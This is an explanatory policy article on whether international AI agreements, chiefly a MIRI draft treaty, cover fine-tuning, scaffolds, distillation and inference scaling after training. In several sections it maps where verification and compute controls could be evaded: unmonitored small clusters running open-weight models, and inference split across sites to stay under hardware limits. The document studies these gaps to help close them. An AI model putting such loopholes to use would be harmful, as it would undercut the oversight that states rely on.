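# Covering deployment, fine-tuning and inference compute in international AI agreements

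## What can change in an AI model after training

An international AI agreement is a treaty or looser arrangement in which governments accept limits or duties concerning advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals regulate what goes into making a powerful model: the specialised chips, the data centres that hold them, and the long computation, called a training run, that produces the model. This leaves a good deal uncovered, because the company that trained the model, other companies that obtain it, and the people who use it can all make it more capable afterwards, some of them without any further training.

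An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with an input (such as a question, a photograph or a folder of program code) to calculate an output. Training adjusts these numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train it. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so ten thousand of them running at full speed would need about twelve days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

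### One model and the people who changed it

Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in 2025, went through nearly every step that matters. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model of 1.04 trillion parameters and a first large training run, called pre-training, on 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter in use, the run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

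Moonshot then began post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. Its engineers generated demonstrations of tool use on a large scale and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to favour attempts that score well. Reinforcement learning requires good tasks and reliable grading. It also requires inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer or an action, because the model must attempt each task before the scoring rule can grade the attempt.

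Moonshot continued training after the first large run. According to Kimi, Moonshot's model brand, the next version, K2.5, was trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Both versions are open-weight models, meaning that Moonshot published their parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them, and nobody can recall the copies.

Cursor, an American maker of programming software whose product is now called Grok Build, built its model Composer 2 by training K2.5 further. This made Cursor a downstream modifier, meaning someone who changes a model that another party developed. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's engineers first continued the pre-training on a mixture of mostly code. They then added a short phase of fine-tuning, which is post-training on a smaller and narrower set of examples (here, selected coding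 tasks). Finally, they ran large-scale reinforcement learning inside replicas of the company's own product. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's in-house software engineering test, against 36.0% for K2.5.

Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform. Fireworks is an inference provider, meaning it runs models on its own or rented machines and sells access to them. The clusters that produced Composer 2's practice attempts were in the United States and Europe. They needed no direct link to the machines doing the training, because the updated parameters were sent through ordinary cloud storage. Inspecting a single large site would therefore have missed much of the work.

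The chain ends with the deployer, a person or organisation that puts the system to use (such as a software firm that gives Cursor to its engineers), and the user, who interacts with it directly. One company can hold several of these roles. Cursor, for example, modified the model, wrote the software around it and sells the result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates the roles in much the same way, because the developer who trains a model is often not the party that runs it.

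A Cursor employee quoted in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) put the base model's contribution to Composer 2 at roughly a quarter. For the successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same K2.5 parameters, Cursor's *Composer* page gives the company's share of the compute as 85%. The rule of thumb puts Moonshot's two long runs together at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. If that is the remaining 15%, the total for Composer 2.5 is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Moonshot's post-training and depends on how Cursor counted compute. Still, on these figures, the modifier took the model over the threshold. Outsiders could not have known this when Composer 2 launched, because Cursor did not name the model it had built on. The Decoder reports that the base model's identity came out after Moonshot's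 staff looked into it.

### Changes that leave the parameters alone

Users can greatly improve K2.5's performance without changing its parameters. One way is to add a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Cursor's scaffold lets Composer read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, Kimi reports 31.5% for K2.5 alone and 51.8% with search, a web browser and a program for running code.

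An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. One of Cursor's test tasks gives the agent a short complaint that a program reports failure even though a retry succeeded. To solve it, the agent has to read the code, go through server logs full of irrelevant warnings, and trace the fault to a bug in a separate build tool. K2.5 can also divide a job among up to 100 sub-agents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls.

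Inference scaling means using more computation on each task at the time of use to get better results. One simple technique, listed by Pistillo and colleagues (2025) in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, is to ask a model the same question several times and keep the best answer. The customer pays for this computation. Cursor, for example, charges $2.50 per million tokens of Composer 2.5's output. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a deep mathematical problem can be given a thousand times the usual amount of computation and an easy one no extra. More pre-training, by contrast, raises the cost of every task. Pistillo and colleagues note that when a system has very many users, its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

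Legal definitions often depend on whether the parameters changed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, though it notes that there is no common distinction between the two. Under these definitions, a duty to notify whenever "the model" changes would cover Cursor's short fine-tuning phase but not the tools that added twenty points to K2.5's exam score.

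| Change | Who usually makes it | Alters the parameters? | What it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Developer | Yes | Thousands of chips, trillions of tokens |
| Post-training | Developer or downstream modifier | Yes | Graded tasks, and inference for the attempts |
| Fine-tuning | Downstream modifier, sometimes the deployer | Yes | A small, well-chosen data set |
| Distillation | Developer or downstream modifier | Yes, in the model that learns | Outputs of a stronger or better-informed model |
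| Quantisation | Inference provider or user | Yes, by rounding them | Very little |
| Scaffolding | Modifier, deployer or user | No | Programming, then more inference per task |
| Inference scaling | Whoever pays for the use | No | Chips at the time of use |

The division is not strict, because distillation can move an improvement made at the time of use into the parameters. Distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a small example. When the model had tried to call a tool that did not exist, engineers went back to that point, inserted a reminder listing the available tools, and measured how the reminder shifted the model's choices. They then trained the model to choose the same way without the reminder. Ord describes a much larger version, in which developers run a model with a great deal of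 inference, train the next version to match the result directly, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with a search through thousands of possible continuations as the teacher.

Ordinary use can also lead to changes in a model's parameters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns customers' reactions into a reward signal, updates the weights, then tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. EU legislators chose to count the compute used for activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", but it is unclear which deployment that means for a model with several new versions a day.

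Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. This may change every number in the file while leaving the model's abilities much the same, so a rule covering "any change to the parameters" would also cover routine compression. But Ansari lists compression onto consumer hardware among the ways in which capability falls outside rules written for training.

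### Why drafters chose training compute

Although models can change after training, training compute has advantages as a basis for legal duties. The main one, according to Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), is that it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, if imperfectly. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can calculate the total compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protecting the parameters against theft, before the model is trained. Capability tests cannot be used this early because they require a model to test.

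Large-scale training is also concentrated among a few developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost some $70 million in chip rental alone, assuming optimistic prices, and that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost a tenth of that. Buying the hardware costs more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) values a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the scale at which leading companies work in 2026, at three to five billion dollars, with a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. A high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms, and the few developers it covers have facilities that are hard to hide. Companies that rent out computing power could in principle confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. In practice, regulators have not reached that point. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds that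 existing regimes rely on figures that developers report about themselves.

The third reason is that training compute has tracked capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Models with lower error have tended to be more capable, and more capable models have tended to have more scope for harm. These relationships are imprecise, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and would base the choice of safeguards on that examination.

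Training compute has since become less closely linked to capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. However, Epoch AI counts only the final run and expects training compute to rise again with the next flagship model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists reinforcement learning and inference compute as factors that have become relatively more important. Ansari goes furthest, claiming that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier.

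Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also wrote that measuring every fine-tuned variant again would be unworkable. The first reason no longer holds, because the developer that modified the base model to make Composer 2.5 added 85% of its total compute. The second reason is stronger now that one company can release a new variant every five hours.

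### Duties on development and duties on use

Duties in an AI agreement are of two kinds. Development-focused obligations apply to chips, facilities or training runs. For example, a developer must report a training run above a certain size, or a state must license large data centres. Use-based obligations depend on who runs a model, how they run it or for what purpose. An inference provider might have to check who its customers are, or a deployer might have to keep an agent away from the controls of a power grid. Ord distinguishes dangerous objects from dangerous uses of objects, and places compute thresholds firmly in the first category.

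The EU's AI Act already combines a compute threshold with prohibited practices and rules for sensitive applications such as hiring and education. Heim and Koessler think that most requirements in a full framework should not depend on training compute. Rules for the most advanced models focus more on developers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), both the legal compute thresholds and the leading companies' own safety frameworks specify what developers must do as capability rises, but largely leave open who downstream may obtain that capability.

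If an agreement had imposed duties on every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, Moonshot would have had none for either of its pre-training runs, by the rough arithmetic above. Cursor might have had some, depending on whether its work counted as a new run or as an adjustment to an old model. Fireworks would not have had any as a provider, and neither would a programmer who gave K2.5 a browser and a hundred sub-agents.

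A use-based duty could reach any of them, but it has drawbacks that a rule for a handful of developers avoids. There would be millions of people to supervise. Ansari notes that checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking a training run does not. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no provider to check the requests. Drafters therefore have to find out how much the development-focused duties miss, and then whether use-based duties can cover it on terms that states would accept and could verify.

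## Checking what a draft agreement leaves uncovered

A drafter can find the gaps by listing activities that would make a model more capable and checking whether a clause requires somebody to report, limit or stop each one. The definitions need as much attention as the duties, because a ban on large "training runs" covers only what the agreement defines as a training run. Commentary needs to be considered separately from the articles, because it may explain what the drafters wanted but would not bind states.

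The fullest draft available for this exercise is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its fifteen articles, each with notes, aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the definitions up to date. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

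### The limits and the definitions behind them

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. A permitted run above 10²² FLOP requires an advance report with all the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP have no oversight.

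Article V requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility under monitoring. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any training run after pre-training, as well as all training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Without that addition, a company could train a published model further, call the work pre-training, and claim the looser limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

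Article II also defines "methods used to create frontier models". The term covers architectures, data curation and training algorithms, among other things, but excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting" (choosing the wording of the input). Scher and colleagues never use the term in the operative articles, so the exclusion has no direct legal effect. But a state that wanted to leave scaffold research unrestricted could still cite it as evidence of the drafters' intent. Drafters should either delete a defined term that no duty uses or add a duty that uses it.

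The limits apply to each run, and no clause adds successive runs together, so a company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, might stay below the limit each time but exceed it in total. It is also unclear whether practice attempts in reinforcement learning count towards the limits. Those attempts are inference, so someone modifying a model could argue that only the updates "optimise" the parameters.

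### What a cluster below the limit can do

Sixteen H100s at full use perform 16 × 989 trillion operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. Dividing each threshold by this daily total gives the number of days the cluster would need to reach it.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 (largest unmonitored cluster) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
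| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues reach the same 7.3 days and two years from different assumptions. They assume the chips run at half capacity but use a lower-precision number format, in which an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second, so the two factors cancel. At half capacity in the higher-precision format, all the times would double.

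The authors conclude that people could reach 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips, but that reaching the prohibited level for a new model would take two years, which makes it somewhat impractical. Modifying an existing model is prohibited at 10²³ FLOP. The authors do not calculate how long that would take, but it comes to 73 days on hardware that a small company could afford. They mention lowering the chip limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which would increase the time to about five months.

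The same cluster can also run a strong model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Barnett is also a co-author of the draft agreement. So someone could run a leading open-weight model within the hardware limit, where no inspector would see it.

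### Five activities run through the text

| Activity | Clause that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune (2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | Articles II and IV | Allowed without a report |
| Large fine-tune of a published model (3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Articles II and IV | Banned |
| New scaffold | Article VIII, arguably | Allowed unless the Technical Body restricts the research |
| Thousandfold rise in inference | None, unless the model is doing prohibited research | Allowed |
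| Agent released to the public | Article I, if the agent is superintelligent | Otherwise allowed |

Suppose the small fine-tune trains Kimi K2.5 on another 100 million tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or some twenty minutes on 16 H100s. Article IV exempts a training run this small. For a model like K2.5, the exemption covers up to roughly 50 billion tokens, whatever the purpose of the data. Inspectors would see the data for a declared run, but nobody has to declare a run this small.

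Composer 2.5 is an example of a large fine-tune. On the rough estimate in the previous section, Cursor's own share of the compute was about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 340 times the cap on post-training, so Article IV would clearly ban it. Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for the rule. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights, and nobody can stop people from using those. But a large modification takes enough chips that inspectors have a chance of finding it.

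A training threshold is a poor fit for inference. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so a 10,000-token answer from K2.5 needs around 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A thousand times as much is 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the draft's lowest threshold and would take a single H100 at full speed about eleven minutes. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform close to 10²⁴ FLOP of inference a day without breaching the draft. Article VII, on checking how chips are used, refers to "permitted inference" and allows the Technical Body to slow chips down only so that inspectors can tell what the chips are doing.

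Some clauses would still limit inference indirectly. Article VI lets the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips, which would in time cap total inference. Article V puts every large cluster where inspectors can reach it, so they would have the means to supervise large-scale inference, although the draft creates no duty to do so.

The one exception is Article VIII, which forbids states to conduct or allow prohibited research, whether a person or a model does the work. A company that set a thousand agents to search for a prohibited training method would be in breach. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of the draft, facilities must be able to confirm that their chips perform no prohibited training "or research", but Article VII itself gives only large-scale training as an example of what inspectors look for. Drafters should decide deliberately whether inspectors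 also check for research, because that would mean examining what people ask their models to do.

The draft restricts the released agent least. Article I bans the deployment of superintelligence but not of anything weaker. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models from declared training, but the Body uses the results to revise the thresholds, and no clause lets it delay a release. It can order a pause only in training runs. Article XIII does not cover a model older than the agreement unless someone trains it further in a declared run. Yet the notes on the article justify it partly by the chance that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better.

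The draft's broadest duty on deployment applies to withdrawing states. Under Article XV, they must help certify that they will be unable to deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds, while members may keep running theirs. Scher and colleagues also include duties on use in the stages they sketch as a possible path to the agreement. The United States and China would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would later notify each other before major deployments. Neither commitment appears in the draft's fifteen articles. When states negotiate in stages, someone has to check that the final text keeps the early commitments.

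### Whether the research article reaches scaffolds

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not by itself pause AI progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to raise capability. Article VIII of the draft addresses this gap by restricting research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. The Technical Body's Research Controls division determines which of this research states must monitor and which they must prohibit.

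Scaffold research arguably falls under the draft's research prohibition. The list of restricted topics opens with "includes", so it need not be complete. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover algorithmic progress generally, and they name algorithms used in inference. The Research Controls division can also redefine what it restricts. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can change the restrictions immediately for thirty days.

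The article's wording, however, favours reading scaffold-building as unrestricted. The only item on the list about algorithms for making models more capable covers "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", and a scaffold is not a training method. The other items are distributed training, chip manufacture and chip design. The article expressly encourages research on specific applications, and most scaffolds are built for one, such as programming. It also governs research, whereas much scaffold-building is ordinary product engineering. Until the division ruled otherwise, a state could reasonably treat all scaffold-building as unrestricted.

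Article II defines AI as a "computational system", so a model and its scaffold together can count as one AI. If the pair amounted to a superintelligence, the ban in Article I would apply, but by then the agreement would have failed in its purpose.

A drafter could close the gap by adding "or running" to the restriction on improving methods for training general-purpose systems, but enforcing the wider restriction would be much harder. The draft's checks on research rely on interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, which is conceivable for the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a great many of those could write a scaffold. A narrower rule, such as one covering only scaffolds that automate AI research, would involve fewer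 people but require a test of what a scaffold is for.

### How other proposals compare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international limits on AI. Four focus on verification and do not specify thresholds. The other four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives the thresholds in these four, with limits on processing speed converted into H100s.

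| Proposal | Training ban above | Training under licence or monitoring above | Rule for post-training | Limit on hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for modifications that increase capability | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
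| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The thresholds for the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, but the last two columns matter more for activities after training. Miotti and colleagues base their licence requirement on a rise in capability and give no FLOP figure, so it could cover a small fine-tune that the MIRI draft exempts. Whether it would cover a scaffold depends on the meaning of "modification".

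A limit on hardware speed can restrain inference as well as training, because it applies to the machines whatever they are running. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 116 days at a facility operating at Aguirre's upper limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, and just over three years at Miotti and colleagues' limit, which is ten times lower. Such limits restrain inference less, because an operator can answer separate requests at separate sites, with no fast connection between them, and so keep each site below the limit.

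Thresholds in actual law are narrower. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and the 10²⁶ threshold in US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, both measure training compute, and neither attaches any duty to the amount of inference. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cited both as examples of the focus on large training runs and added that international coordination might one day have to turn to inference or post-training. Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft, so its omission of inference was deliberate.

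### Why the authors left inference free

Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. If they succeed, nobody needs to supervise inference, because no existing model could do catastrophic harm, however long it ran. They set the training limit low because researchers cannot reliably predict which capabilities a new model will have.

A second argument concerns hardware. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. States could therefore supervise training by watching a limited number of large sites, but to contain a dangerous model they would have to find every small cluster that could hold a copy. Even if a state deleted the model, it could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copies.

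Leaving inference unrestricted also makes the agreement easier to accept. Companies could keep selling their existing services, and member states could keep and use their chips, while non-members would lose access to new ones. The authors concede that controls on inference would be more invasive than anything in their draft.

In discussing objections, they also acknowledge a weakness, citing inference scaling as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs. They expect the agreement to suffice if states adopt it soon, but warn that delay could make the situation worse. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and those would already be monitored. This is reassuring about a thousandfold increase in inference on a very hard problem, but much less so about a model that is dangerous at ordinary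 levels of use.

### Whether the defence still holds

Barnett argues that the defence no longer holds once a "catastrophically dangerous" model exists. He includes models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop such a system, or be modified into either kind. Scher and colleagues had similarly written that governments would have to control inference as well as training once an AI could substantially automate AI development. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously meet that condition. A year later, Barnett still treated existing systems as safe to leave running.

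Newer evidence comes from a November 2026 assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Even at the bottom of METR's range, the same share would mean that AI made progress nearly a quarter faster.

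Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automating the research must be a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

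The evidence covers only one company, and the 80% is a guess. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and that Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Neither MIRI text defines "substantially". The measured speed-up also comes from a company with expert staff and enormous computing resources, and someone running a copy of the same model on 16 chips could test far fewer ideas. However, Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone.

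Still, a model that makes a leading laboratory progress 1.7 times as fast substantially helps develop its successors, on any ordinary reading. If those successors would be as dangerous as MIRI believes, the strongest models of late 2026 probably already meet Barnett's condition, in which case the argument for leaving their use unregulated no longer holds by its own terms. This is less certain for open-weight models, which are some months behind, although Barnett's test also counts what a model could become after modification.

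An agreement signed now would therefore need rules for inference from the start. Barnett suggests that monitors could either look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or conducting AI research, or confirm that chips run only approved models. Either way, states would also have to supervise small clusters, at least those able to run the dangerous models. Adding such rules later would be difficult under the MIRI draft. The Technical Body can adjust thresholds and definitions, but Article XIV requires a formal amendment for fundamental changes to the articles' purposes, and either the United States or China could block one.

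## Estimating what extra inference compute adds

A cap on training compute works only if people cannot get the same results by running a smaller model for longer. A handful of studies suggest that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference. There is much less evidence for larger cuts, and the amount of inference needed depends heavily on the task.

### Compute-equivalent gain

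In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert improvements made after training into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement. This lets them compare results across tests, since ten more points on a mathematics exam is not the same amount of progress as ten more on a general-knowledge quiz. To find the gain, C′/C, they take a model trained with C FLOP and record its test score before and after the improvement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the improvement.

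Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50% on an exam when it answers each question once, and 60% when it answers each question twenty times and submits its most common answer. If a model that gives single answers needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to score 60%, the gain is 5, achieved with twenty times as much inference. C and C′ should each be the least training compute that could reach the relevant score, because wasteful training would distort the ratio.

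Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for several techniques that mainly spend more inference. Asking a model to reason step by step took about ten times the inference and gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI). Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best one took about 200 times the inference and gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark. These gains are lower bounds because the team relied on published results and ran no experiments. If an improved model beat the largest unimproved one on record, they knew only that the gain exceeded the ratio between the two.

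A gain of 26 in mathematics does not make a model equal to one with 26 times the training compute, since more training helps with nearly everything. Drafters also cannot add the 2023 gains to the scores of current models. Reasoning models write out long step-by-step working by default before they answer, so their scores already include the gain from doing so.

### Ord's two arguments

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) set out two ways in which inference could undermine training thresholds. He revised them that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

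The first concerns a model already in use. Ord's rule of thumb from February is

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would therefore perform like one trained on about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. Its training compute would still be below both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ in California's AI safety law. The EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo (2025) thinks in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover reasoning at the time of use.

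According to Ord, many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which more computation does not help, and getting past it takes research. But companies have been raising the plateaus. OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The two are different models, so inference does not account for all of o3's lead. In February Ord wrote of inference "breaking" governance by compute thresholds, but by October he wrote only that inference complicates it, and he argued against abandoning thresholds.

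The second argument is that a developer can repeatedly distil the results of heavy inference into a model of the same size during training. AlphaGo Zero did this for a single game, Go. In each round of training, two copies of the program played each other 25,000 times, both using search to look ahead. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it plateaued. With search, its rating was 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without any search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Much of what the extra inference had added was now in the parameters, so using it took no extra compute per move.

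Whether this works for language models is uncertain. Ord lists ways it might fail, including an early plateau and a need for ever larger models, and as of October 2025 he had not seen a laboratory succeed with it. He also notes that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4, with little apparent improvement. Go has a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell good play from bad. Most tasks people do with language models lack such a clear measure of success, though mathematics and programming come closest.

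### A test of both arguments

As a fellow of the MIRI team that wrote the draft agreement, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the two arguments against public data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The test scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and records how many tokens each one writes. The training figures come from Epoch AI and are estimates for most closed models.

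The main analysis uses four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the test runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. Ruiloba Portilla then repeated this within groups of models with similar training compute, and again within groups released in the same half-year.

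In every release period, scores rose with the number of tokens used and then flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Newer models scored higher than older ones with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could also use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. The rate at which extra tokens raised scores showed no consistent trend.

This is evidence against the idea that anyone can improve a small model without limit by paying for more tokens, but it is weaker than it looks. Each point on a curve averages the ten best runs in its band, which may come from ten different models, so the curve does not show what happens when one model gets a larger budget. Exam scores also cannot exceed 100%, so a curve may flatten because no hard questions are left.

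Ruiloba Portilla avoids the first problem by comparing two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b (4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 5.49 × 10²³). The comparison covers scores at low and high reasoning effort, and the larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

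The larger model generally made better use of extra tokens on harder benchmarks. If it gains more from thinking longer on hard problems, extra tokens leave the smaller model further behind, and a training threshold should work best on those problems. This suggests the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison covers only two models from one family and the pattern across benchmarks was only approximate.

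Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence for Ord's second argument. Developers increasingly choose smaller models and more training data than the standard formula for the best use of a training budget recommends. Relative to that formula, models have shrunk by about half every 15 months. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which would suit a developer generating large amounts of training data, but would also suit a company with many customers.

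The cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a fixed set of benchmarks, at a given level of performance is falling by a median of about 73-fold a year. This estimate is unstable. Weighting the trends by their statistical precision gives 32,000-fold, mostly because of one expensive early reasoning model, and leaving out the performance level that model distorts gives 27-fold. All of these figures compare the cheapest model available at one date with the cheapest at another. The decline comes from better small models being released, so a model downloaded last year does not itself become 73 times cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in developers' capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole.

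### The price of a tenfold cut in training

Ruiloba Portilla's most useful number for a drafter is the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute. To score 0.70 on GPQA-Diamond, models trained on about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained on about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

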